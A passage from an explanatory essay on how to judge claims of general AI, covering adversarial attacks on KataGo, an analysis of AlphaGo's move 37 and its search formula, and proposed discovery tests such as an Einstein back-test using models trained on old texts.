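| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defender that went through nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers almost every time, but lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice the differences between the successful versions of the trick and find them all about equally easy to defend against. They also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. An attacker got it to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board kept it from recapturing properly. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

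The repairs helped somewhat. None of the attackers in the lower rows of the table won as often as the original had, and some attacks largely stopped working when the defender searched more. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but finding each new attack takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

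A company whose system fails Legg's test will presumably fix the reported failure and ask for another test. The Go experiments suggest that examiners should give little weight to the fix, because a program can defeat every known version of a trick and still lose to a new one. The examiners need a new search by people who are free to look for variants.

Go programs may be a harsh comparison, because the attacker trained against a fixed opponent that never learned from losing. A person who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. Tseng and colleagues mention updating the program during an attack as a promising alternative defence. A general system that learned from its failures might still have holes, but an opponent could exploit each one for only a short time.

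### Which failures should count

Fridman objected, telling Hassabis that experts might take an extraordinary system for granted within weeks and focus on whatever it still got wrong. He added that people have obvious limits too, such as his own stumbling speech.

Most people would fail a test of common human abilities if one failure of any kind were enough to fail it. Suppose a typical adult has a 99% chance of being able to do any given task on a list of 1,000 things that most people can do. If these abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in 23,000 could do everything on the list. Abilities are related, so the true share would be higher, but most of us can't do something that nearly everyone else can, such as recognise faces or find the way back to a parked car.

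The examiners therefore need a rule about which failures count, and they should apply it to people and machines alike. A reasonable rule is to count a failure if most adults can do the task, the system still fails when the examiner changes the wording and details, and the same weakness impairs some larger activity that people ordinarily manage. A failure doesn't count if the system can work around it without help. For example, people reliably misjudge the lengths of lines in some optical illusions, but they can use a ruler when they need the right answer. This rule excludes most trivial failures, because they don't impair any larger activity, and it excludes purely perceptual failures when the system has its own way to check what it perceives.

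One of Legg's examples of weaknesses in leading models is counting how many lines meet at one dot in a diagram of dots joined by lines. Most adults can do this by looking, but the models of December 2025 were not good at it, and the same weakness would hamper them in reading a wiring plan or an underground map. It counts as a failure if the model confidently gives a wrong number and carries on, but not if it gets the right number by enlarging that part of the picture or writing a short program to trace the lines. Legg expected developers to fix such problems within a few years, so an examiner would have to try the diagram again on each new model.

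The other failure is more serious. Models don't automatically update what they know when they meet something new, as Tom's Guide reported in autumn 2026. Legg points out that employers don't expect new employees to know everything, but do expect them to learn. Nearly all adults can learn on the job, and the weakness affects almost any job that lasts for months. A model can partly compensate by writing itself notes, so the rule requires the examiner to check how well the notes work. The building firm's imaginary bookkeeper kept notes and still failed at its job. The failure counts as long as a model's notes regularly leave out what it needs later.

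KataGo's weakness also counts against a claim that it plays Go without holes, if it is compared with human players. Amateurs easily learn to protect a ring of stones, but KataGo kept losing to new variants of the attack. Losing the ring usually decides the game, and even 10 million search visits didn't reliably save KataGo.

### When to stop

No finite search can prove that there are no tasks the system fails. Critics can always ask for more time, and someone determined not to call anything AGI can keep looking forever. But engineers have the same problem with bridges and aircraft, and they deal with it by agreeing on the inspection beforehand.

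An agreement about AGI would have to specify how many searchers there are, and their skills, time, computing power and access to the system. Computing power is especially important because people had used KataGo for years without discovering the ring trick, and the program that found it needed 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A few hundred experts typing questions for two months would probably be a weaker search. The agreement must also define which tasks are cognitive, so that nobody argues afterwards about whether driving a car, LeCun's example, was one. Independent judges should apply the rule about which failures count, because both the company and its critics have a reason to interpret it in their own favour.

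The stopping rule must prevent searchers from extending the search because they found nothing, and the company from ending it early to launch a product. The organisers should also publish every attempt. Suppose a system has many holes, the company repairs only the ones that searchers report, and each search has an 80% chance of finding another. The chance that at least one of five searches finds nothing is 67%, and the public will get a false impression if the company announces only that search.

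Searchers with a fixed budget can report how much time and computing they needed to find the first failure that counted, as well as whether the system passed. Tseng and colleagues compare Go programs in a similar way, by how much computing it takes to train an attacker that beats them. Hassabis estimated that one person would need a few minutes to find a failure in the systems of May 2025. If the same kind of team later needed a day, and then several weeks, people could see that failures were becoming harder to find, even if they never agreed on how long a search would be enough.

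## What AlphaGo's move 37 was and what it showed

A single feat that convinced everyone would settle the question of whether a system has general intelligence much faster than a search for failures. People who hope for such a feat often compare it to move 37, which AlphaGo played on 10 March 2016 in the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

### A stone on the fifth line

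Go is played on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of it at the end wins. A player typically has about 200 moves to choose from, according to Banks (2016). Territory is easiest to surround near the edge, so players count lines inwards from there to describe positions. Players traditionally place stones on the third line to secure territory along the side, and on the fourth line to give up some of that security for influence over the centre.

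A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, because the opponent then gets only a thin strip of territory. Lee had just put a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo's reply, move 37, was a shoulder hit from the fifth line. This let Lee take a wider strip, which most players considered too much to give away.

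According to a contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then called it bad, and finally accepted it. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, was advising DeepMind's team. He was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the move connected with stones already on the board. Lee took unusually long to answer and resigned after 211 moves. He had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but DeepMind quotes him as saying that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

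The best-known fact about the move is how unlikely a human player was to choose it. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture says AlphaGo calculated the chance as one in ten thousand.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan. The version that played Lee worked similarly but had improved networks.

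The *policy network* predicts which move a strong human player would make. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. On new positions, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. The network gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses as the move's *prior*.

The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, the researchers first copied the policy network and trained the copy to win instead of imitate people, by having it play earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The researchers then used the copy to generate more than 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each. An earlier attempt that used many positions from each human game had failed because the network memorised the results.

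Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its priors came from the original network than from the stronger copy. They suggest that this is because people consider several promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Human habits therefore determined which moves AlphaGo considered first, but self-play strongly influenced how it evaluated moves.

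The search consists of many simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position and evaluates the position it reaches. The evaluation is the average of the value network's estimate and the result of one *playout*, a quick game played to the end by a much simpler policy. At every step the search follows the move with the highest score, which is

*Q* + 5 · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

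where

- *Q* is the average evaluation of the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win
- *P* is the move's prior
- *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through this position
- *n* is the number of those simulations that tried this move.

The second term is an exploration bonus. It is proportional to the move's prior, shrinks as the search tries the move, and grows slowly while the search tries other moves. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. If a different move has the highest average evaluation, AlphaGo searches for longer before choosing.

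### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the constant 5 in the formula. Suppose there are only two legal moves. The ordinary move has a prior of 0.9999, and its evaluation is always 0.04, equivalent to a 52% chance of winning. The rare move has a prior of 0.0001. Its evaluation is 0.10, equivalent to a 55% chance, but the search uses a value of 0 until it tries the move.

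| Simulations so far | Visits to ordinary move | Score of ordinary move | Visits to rare move | Score of rare move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 + 0.158 = 0.198 | 0 | 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 + 0.050 = 0.090 | 0 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| about 21,800 | about 21,800 | 0.04 + 0.034 = 0.074 | 0 | 0 + 0.074 = 0.074 |
| one more | about 21,800 | 0.04 + 0.034 = 0.074 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.037 = 0.137 |
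| 44,000 | about 21,800 | 0.04 + 0.048 = 0.088 | about 22,200 | 0.10 + 0.000 = 0.100 |

For the first 21,800 simulations, the search tries only the ordinary move. Its bonus shrinks while the rare move's bonus grows, until the rare move has the higher score and the search tries it. From then on the rare move stays ahead because its evaluation is better. By 44,000 simulations it has more visits than the ordinary move, so AlphaGo would play it. After a million simulations it would have about 92% of the visits.

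AlphaGo could examine about 60,000 positions a second, so it would have tried the rare move in less than half a second. This estimate is simplified, because a real search has some 200 moves to consider and its evaluations vary from one simulation to the next. If the rare move's first playout ended in a loss, its average would fall to −0.45, and the search wouldn't try it again until it had run about 3.9 million simulations. That would take a little over a minute, and AlphaGo could spend that long on an important move. So a low prior delays the search in finding a good move, but doesn't prevent it from doing so if it has enough time.

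### An exact sense of "a move 37"

The phrase "move 37" has since come to stand for surprising ideas from AI systems in general. The news site El Balad reports that the Wall Street Journal marked the move's tenth anniversary in August 2026 by describing such inventions as commonplace in fields from medicine to programming. A stricter definition, based on how AlphaGo found the move, would have three conditions:

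- **Improbable.** A model of human practice gives the move a probability below some small figure chosen beforehand, such as 1 in 1,000.
- **Better.** A judge other than the program that chose the move rates it above the best move people would ordinarily play, by more than the judge's margin of error.
- **Confirmed.** What happens afterwards supports the judge's rating.

All three conditions are necessary. A move can be excellent without being surprising if any professional would have played it, and surprising moves are usually bad. The third condition is needed because the judge might make the same mistakes as the program.

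### How improbable it was

The one-in-10,000 figure is a prediction, presumably by the policy network, and not a count of moves people played. If the network's training hadn't changed since the Fan match, the figure applies to strong amateurs on an internet server, not to professionals. Nobody can check it for this position, because the position will never come up in 10,000 human games.

Professionals' reactions suggest that the move was very unusual. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it creative and unique. One user in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen reports that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but wasn't sure it was this one.

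But the idea behind the move wasn't entirely new. Another user in the thread pointed out that Takemiya, a top professional, had reduced his opponents' positions from as high as the sixth line when building a large area in the centre. He too let them have territory on the fourth line, so he would probably have approved of AlphaGo's move. AlphaGo is better described as having used a rare idea where almost nobody would have thought of it than as having invented a new one.

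Move 37's low probability is impressive only because the move was also good. Unlikely moves are easy to find. Suppose the policy network gives 99% of the probability to 20 of 200 legal moves. The other 180 share the remaining 1%, so their average probability is about 1 in 18,000. A program that played at random would choose one of these 180 moves nine times out of ten, and most of them are terrible.

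### Whether it was better

AlphaGo's own evaluation isn't independent evidence, because AlphaGo chose the move. The best later evidence comes from KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange (a move and the opponent's reply).

This is good evidence that the shoulder hit was right, with a small reservation about its timing. KataGo learned by self-play, so the move's fame would not have influenced its choice. But a program's ranking of a move above the ordinary alternatives doesn't show how much better it is. The difference might be several points or a fraction of one.

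KataGo can also be wrong. Husna (2024) tested it on Go endgames that a computer can solve exactly and found that it had difficulty matching the exact solver. Husna describes KataGo as similar to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, so KataGo and AlphaGo may share some weaknesses. Nobody can calculate perfect play as early in the game as move 37.

A more direct check would be to have a strong program play both sides of many games from the position after move 37, and the same number from the position after the best ordinary move. A researcher would need more than 2,000 games from each position to distinguish a 55% chance of winning from a 52% chance.

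### Whether it decided the game

AlphaGo's win is very weak evidence about any one move. If move 37 raised its chance of winning from 52% to 55%, as in the illustrative calculation, a win was only 1.06 times as likely with the move as without it. Anyone arguing that the move decided the game would have to show how it led to the win.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, says that the shoulder hit at move 37 made AlphaGo's whole plan in the area work. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut through Lee's stones, much earlier than players usually make this kind of threat and without the preparation they consider necessary. It added another stone nearby at move 29 and, by Kierulf's account, ended up with about 10 points of territory there. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) attributes Lee's defeat to middle-game play in the centre, where the shoulder hit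 would have helped AlphaGo, and gives the final margin as a few points.

A different move would have changed the rest of the game, including the territory Lee got on the right side in return, so subtracting the 10 points from AlphaGo's total does not show that it would have lost without move 37.

Professionals disagreed about when the game turned. An Younggil admired Lee's answer to the shoulder hit and thought control changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

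Other moments in the game may have mattered as much as move 37. One viewer of *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond reviews the game, recalled that in the 2016 commentary the professional Takao Shinji thought a later fight at the bottom of the board had clearly favoured Lee. Two viewers remembered that another professional, Myungwan Kim, had been especially impressed by move 81. These memories are second-hand, but they fit the other evidence, which indicates that move 37 probably helped but does not show that it was decisive. AlphaGo also won three other games in the match without that move.

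Game five shows why move 37 was not a reason to trust every surprising move AlphaGo made, even in games it won. *Game 5*, Fan's commentary for DeepMind, describes how AlphaGo had a chance to settle a fight on the left but made an exchange at move 58 that let its own group die. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning barely changed, and it went on to win. Fan calls the choice foolish for anyone looking for the best move, though he thinks the dead stones had some use later. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would give away points if its estimate of that chance stayed high.

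### Lee's move 78

Three days after move 37, Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, move 78. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) calls the move brilliant and says that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. AlphaGo's play then deteriorated, and it resigned after 180 moves. Fan, who studied AlphaGo's data, describes it as confused in that game.

The search formula could be one reason AlphaGo would miss such a move. In the illustrative calculation, the search did not try a move with a prior of 0.0001 until it had run 21,800 simulations. The current board position gets millions of simulations, so AlphaGo will eventually examine its own unlikely moves. A position several moves ahead may get only a few thousand, so the search may never examine an equally unlikely reply by the opponent. If the policy network gave move 78 a very low prior, AlphaGo could have played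 into the position without ever considering that move.

This can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo could search the new position at length, and it still chose a bad reply. Its evaluations of the position were probably wrong as well. In June of that year, DeepMind's team said they had fixed the weakness.

Move 78 also shows why the definition needs an independent judge. It surprised AlphaGo and won the game, but that doesn't show it was better than Lee's ordinary alternatives, so it may only look like a human move 37. If AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, a better reply existed, and Lee's move may have worked only because AlphaGo didn't find it.

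Move 37 was brilliant, but it was poor evidence of reliability, even within Go. A person who saw only that move might have concluded that AlphaGo understood Go more deeply than any human, yet a human beat it three days later. The stronger programs that followed could still fall into traps that *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as easy for a person to see.

### What the move established

The move showed that Go players' shared judgement, built up over about 2,500 years, had led them to dismiss a good move. A year later DeepMind (2017) collected comments from professionals about AlphaGo's influence. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, said that players felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". DeepMind chose which comments to publish, but KataGo's analysis also supports the shoulder hit, which is independent reason to think that the old advice was too strict.

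Move 37 also showed that a system first trained to imitate human examples can go beyond them and find good moves that people would reject. AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a very low probability, but the search examined it anyway, and evaluations based partly on self-play favoured it.

None of this is evidence of generality. AlphaGo's networks accept only a description of a 19-by-19 Go board. The policy network can output only probabilities for moves, and the value network only an estimate of who will win. AlphaGo wasn't even fully general within Go. White gets extra points for moving second, and Silver and colleagues had trained the value network only for games where White gets 7.5. When they tested AlphaGo in handicap games, they kept the 7.5 points and changed the usual handicap rules to suit the network.

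The best argument for a wider significance is that AlphaGo learned through general-purpose techniques, as Silver and colleagues stressed, whereas programmers wrote the evaluation rules of the chess machine Deep Blue by hand. They hoped that similar techniques would reach human level in other fields, and DeepMind later extended the approach to chess and shogi. But a method can apply to many tasks even if each system built with it performs only one. This method also depended on exact rules, a clear winner and the ability to play millions of practice games easily. The building firm's imaginary bookkeeper could not play out its six months in advance to see which remark it should write down.

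A program that can only play one game can meet all three conditions for a move 37, so meeting them isn't sufficient for AGI. Meeting them isn't necessary for minimal AGI either, because most people never do anything comparable in any field.

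## Proposals for a "move 37" of general intelligence

Move 37 came from a program that could only play Go, so a comparable moment for AGI has to be a different kind of feat. In their 2025 interview, Fridman asked Hassabis what the "move 37 of AGI" might be. Hassabis gave two examples, which also appear in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Timeline for AGI*. A system might propose a new hypothesis about physics, as Einstein did, or it might invent a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go, rather than just a new strategy within Go.

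Hassabis didn't think one such feat would be enough to establish general intelligence. The same system should probably manage several, in different fields, and examiners should still check it for weaknesses. DeepMind would also ask the world's experts in the field to examine how the system works. He and Fridman imagined the team waiting two or three months before announcing anything.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis added art to the list. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him as saying that an AGI would need to invent a completely new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, not just imitate existing ones. Hassabis also said that proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one.

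### The Einstein test, with two different dates

Hassabis suggested checking the physics feat with a *back-test*, in which a system gets only the knowledge available at some past date and must make a discovery that people made later. In the 2025 interview he set the date at 1900 and asked for both special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he moved the date to 1911 and asked only for general relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." This claim is bolder than his 2025 one because it treats a single feat as sufficient.

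The change of date also makes the test easier. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, so nobody in a closed lift can tell gravity from acceleration. He published this idea, the basis of general relativity, that year. In 1911 he used it to predict that starlight bends near the Sun, though he got only half the correct angle. A system with everything printed up to 1911 would have Einstein's starting point, but it would still have to find the equations, which took him four more years and a kind of geometry he learned from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

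Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can find patterns in data and are quickly learning to derive consequences, but can't get from experience to new basic assumptions. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as his example because almost no existing data required a new theory. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, the only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce its errors would also have proposed an unseen planet. He concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

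If Zahavy is right, a model could pass the 1911 version without making the jump, because the main assumption was already in print. The 1900 version removes that assumption, but the model could still find a puzzling experimental result and part of the mathematics of special relativity in its texts. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz preserved the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether.

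### Older tests of originality

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the *Lovelace test* on her remark. A program passes if it produces something, such as a story, and its designers can't explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The program must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults.

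In 2001 programmers wrote most such programs by hand, so an output they couldn't explain would have been remarkable. The designers of a modern neural network can rarely explain in this sense why it wrote one sentence and not another, so it might pass the test even with a dull poem.

In Mark Riedl's *Lovelace 2.0 test* (2014), an evaluator asks for a certain kind of work with any constraints she can put into words, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper that never mentions water, and judges whether the result meets them. Passing doesn't depend on what the designers can explain. A referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average person, so the test is suitable for minimal AGI but would exclude Hassabis's request for a theory of relativity.

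The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did with move 37. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so people can think things they could not have thought before. General relativity, for example, replaced the fixed space of Newton's physics with one that matter bends. The feats Hassabis proposes are meant to be transformational.

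Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A back-test can demonstrate only the first kind. This isn't a defect, since a schoolgirl who worked out general relativity without any exposure to it would be as impressive as Einstein. But the test is valid only if the system has had no exposure to the idea it is meant to discover.

### The argument from a decisive feat

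Anyone who takes such a feat as a *decisive demonstration* of general intelligence relies on three premises:

1. Only a system with general intelligence could achieve the feat.
2. This system achieved it without people supplying the essential parts.
3. Experts can establish that it did.

The argument doesn't imply that a system lacks general intelligence if it never achieves the feat. Einstein already had general intelligence in 1904, before he published his theories of relativity. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) points out that most people could never pass the test, and complains that people invented it only after machines had passed the earlier ones. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence, not AGI.

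Hassabis can reply that his standard is close to Legg's full AGI, and that a few people have made discoveries like this. But a system that developed a new theory of physics, started a new genre of painting and invented a game like Go would have done more than any one person in history, so Musk's objection partly holds even against the higher standard.

### Could a specialised system do it?

Narrow programs have been rediscovering laws of physics for years. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* describes a 2009 program that learned Newton's second law from the motion of a pendulum. According to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?*, Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook, and their system recovered all 100.

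These programs' task was much easier than Einstein's. The researchers had already chosen which quantities to measure, and the programs had to find a formula connecting them. Their success doesn't show that a narrow program could find relativity, but it does show that "rediscovered a law of physics" is far too loose a description of that feat.

Inventing a game is a harder case for Hassabis. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi created *Yavalath*, which a commercial publisher later sold. Two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board of 61 cells. A player wins by getting four stones in a row, but loses by getting three in a row without making four.

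The second rule has consequences that are hard to see in advance. Suppose White has two stones, a gap and another stone in a line. White threatens to fill the gap and win, so Black has to play there. If that stone gives Black three in a row, Black loses. Players can therefore win by forcing their opponents to make losing moves.

Ludi created new games by recombining the rules of existing ones. It then played each game against itself and measured features that Browne had found to be associated with people's enjoyment, such as how uncertain the outcome stayed. It produced nearly 1,400 games and classified only 19 as worth playing. It could do nothing else, and Browne had supplied the stock of rules and the measures of quality.

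Yavalath is obviously not as deep as Go, so Hassabis could say that Ludi failed his test. It would be harder to establish that a new game was as deep as Go. Go players needed many centuries to find out how much there was to learn. A quicker way would be to train a series of programs to play the new game, each of which beats the previous one in three games out of four, and count how long the series gets. But a specialised program could then search for games that score highly on this measure, as Ludi did with its own measures. If judges instead rely on whether people love the game, they may have to wait a generation to find out.

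Boden's categories don't resolve this either. Ludi combined old rules, explored a space of possible games and produced a game with new tactics. That counts as transforming the space if one takes the space to be a single game, but as exploring it if one takes it to be all the games Ludi could express.

Treating a feat as evidence is more reasonable than treating it as proof. Suppose people start by giving a system a 10% chance of being AGI. If an AGI would have a 20% chance of achieving the feat and a lesser system a 2% chance, success raises the 10% to 53%. A second, independent feat with the same probabilities would raise it to 92%. Two feats in physics wouldn't be independent, because whatever special strength produced one could easily produce the other. This is a good reason for Hassabis to insist on feats in several fields.

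### Did the system do it itself?

So far, people have contributed to all of AI's results in physics, in different ways. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He and his colleagues were stuck on the problem but understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analysing the solution and checking it by hand. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI.

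The particle theorist Nathaniel Craig contributed more to a later result. In a statement reproduced in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he says he proposed the strategy and that it went through several rounds of revision with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts before Astra led the final proof.

Requiring a system to work without help would be unfair, since Einstein had Grossmann's help. A sensible rule would allow whatever a scientist normally gets from colleagues and libraries, including calculations, references and criticism. The system itself would have to choose the problem, introduce the essential assumption, and decide which of its attempts deserves attention. People chose the problem in both the gluon case and Craig's, and in Craig's they also supplied the strategy.

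*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from research problems with no published solutions. Each problem would take a leading researcher about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Yet Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that Raju thinks current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth asking. His benchmark can't test for that, because he and his colleagues chose the questions.

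### Can experts recognise it?

According to 24 Канал's *Новий тест Тюрінга* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the physicist David Deutsch in September 2025 whether a system would count as truly intelligent if it solved quantum gravity by itself and could explain why it had done so. Deutsch said it would. *Quantum gravity* is the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, the physics of the very small.

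Physicists had something to apply this to fourteen months later, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, published a preprint on 25 November 2026 proposing a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The paper claims finite answers to calculations that normally give infinity, and derives a well-known formula for the entropy of black holes.

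Experts disagreed about the paper almost immediately. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collected their reactions. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim said that the paper didn't come close to a theory of quantum gravity and solved none of the serious problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, called it worthless and a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was impressed that it contained work that would once have taken years. Altman congratulated the author.

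None of them is an ideal judge. Altman's company paid for the computing, and Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. There was also a lot to read. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde, remarks that nobody has time to read papers any more, and its writer discussed this one with Claude instead. Oppenheim also used Claude, which listed more than ten problems.

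Even if the preprint turned out to be right, it would fail on other grounds. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that, in the division of labour Chandrasekaran describes, the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter. For a feat to be decisive, the machine would have to do these things itself.

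Publication in a journal wouldn't settle the matter either. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes how *Physics Letters B* accepted an article based on work by GPT-5, and Oppenheim later judged the article to be wrong. He warned that such papers can pass peer review because they look technically correct.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in the right form, but a physical theory also has to agree with nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity to show how long checking this takes. In 1915 the theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, whose direction shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws imply. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for decades, so physicists wanted a prediction of something not already known. Observers tested one during a 1919 eclipse by measuring how far the Sun bends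 starlight.

Four years is fairly quick; belief in the ether lasted much longer after Michelson and Morley's experiment. Chandrasekaran's preprint offers nothing anyone can measure at present, so even if it is correct, experts might not be able to confirm it for decades. A system could therefore achieve the feat Altman and Deutsch chose without anyone having enough evidence to say so. Asking the system for its reasons would help physicists find mistakes, but a clear explanation is not evidence that the theory is true.

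The main advantage of a back-test is that the correct answer is already known. General relativity, for example, has passed its experimental tests, and experts could recognise it in an afternoon. The drawback is that much of what has been written since the theory was published contains the answer.

### Models that have read only old texts

Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1911 isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models didn't produce convincing period text. Further training on old text helped, but readers could still tell the results from real period writing, and what a model learned in its original training can leak through. The researchers therefore also trained a small model, GPT-1914, from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914, which they call the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism.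 Training it would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

Later projects show that the guarantee holds only if every date in the collection is right. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Modern text can get into such a collection through a wrong catalogue date or a new introduction to an old book, so they built a filter that removes documents containing anachronistic phrases. An earlier, smaller version of talkie still knew which laws Franklin Roosevelt had signed as president in the 1930s, and the current one knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

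This is hard to prevent in a large collection. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a collection's 20 million documents is a modern text with the wrong date. A filter that catches 95% of these 2,000 texts still leaves 100, and a single popular article about relativity among them could ruin the test.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model, TypewriterLM, and similar ones on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The results generally seemed consistent with the models' cut-off dates, but the researchers didn't think this was enough to rule out leakage of later text into the training data, so they also asked the models direct questions about each event. These questions can't prove that there was no leakage, because a model may fail to answer questions about an event that was in its training data. A modern model also chose the events and marked the answers, which favours events that are famous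 today.

The closest attempt at Hassabis's test is a project called Machina Mirabilis. Its main model, GPT-1900, was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then on additional physics texts. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, developers next used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. A related model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905.

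Explaining why an old theory fails is easier than inventing its replacement. GPT-1900 also had help that no physicist had in 1900, because its developers knew which observations would turn out to matter and trained it on those. Its score is interesting as a measure of reasoning about unfamiliar evidence, but it does not amount to passing the Einstein test. Levine and colleagues also mention Hassabis's question, though talkie could never answer it because its training text runs to the end of 1930, when general relativity was already famous. They propose testing it on later inventions instead, including Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936.

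A failure by any of these models would be very weak evidence about AI in general. Talkie can write computer programs in a language invented long after 1930 if it sees examples, but its correct answers are single lines or small changes to the examples. Errors in scanned text are one cause of its weakness. In a controlled comparison, training on text from ordinary scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. More accurate modern scanning software sometimes inserts modern facts, which is a worse fault for this purpose.

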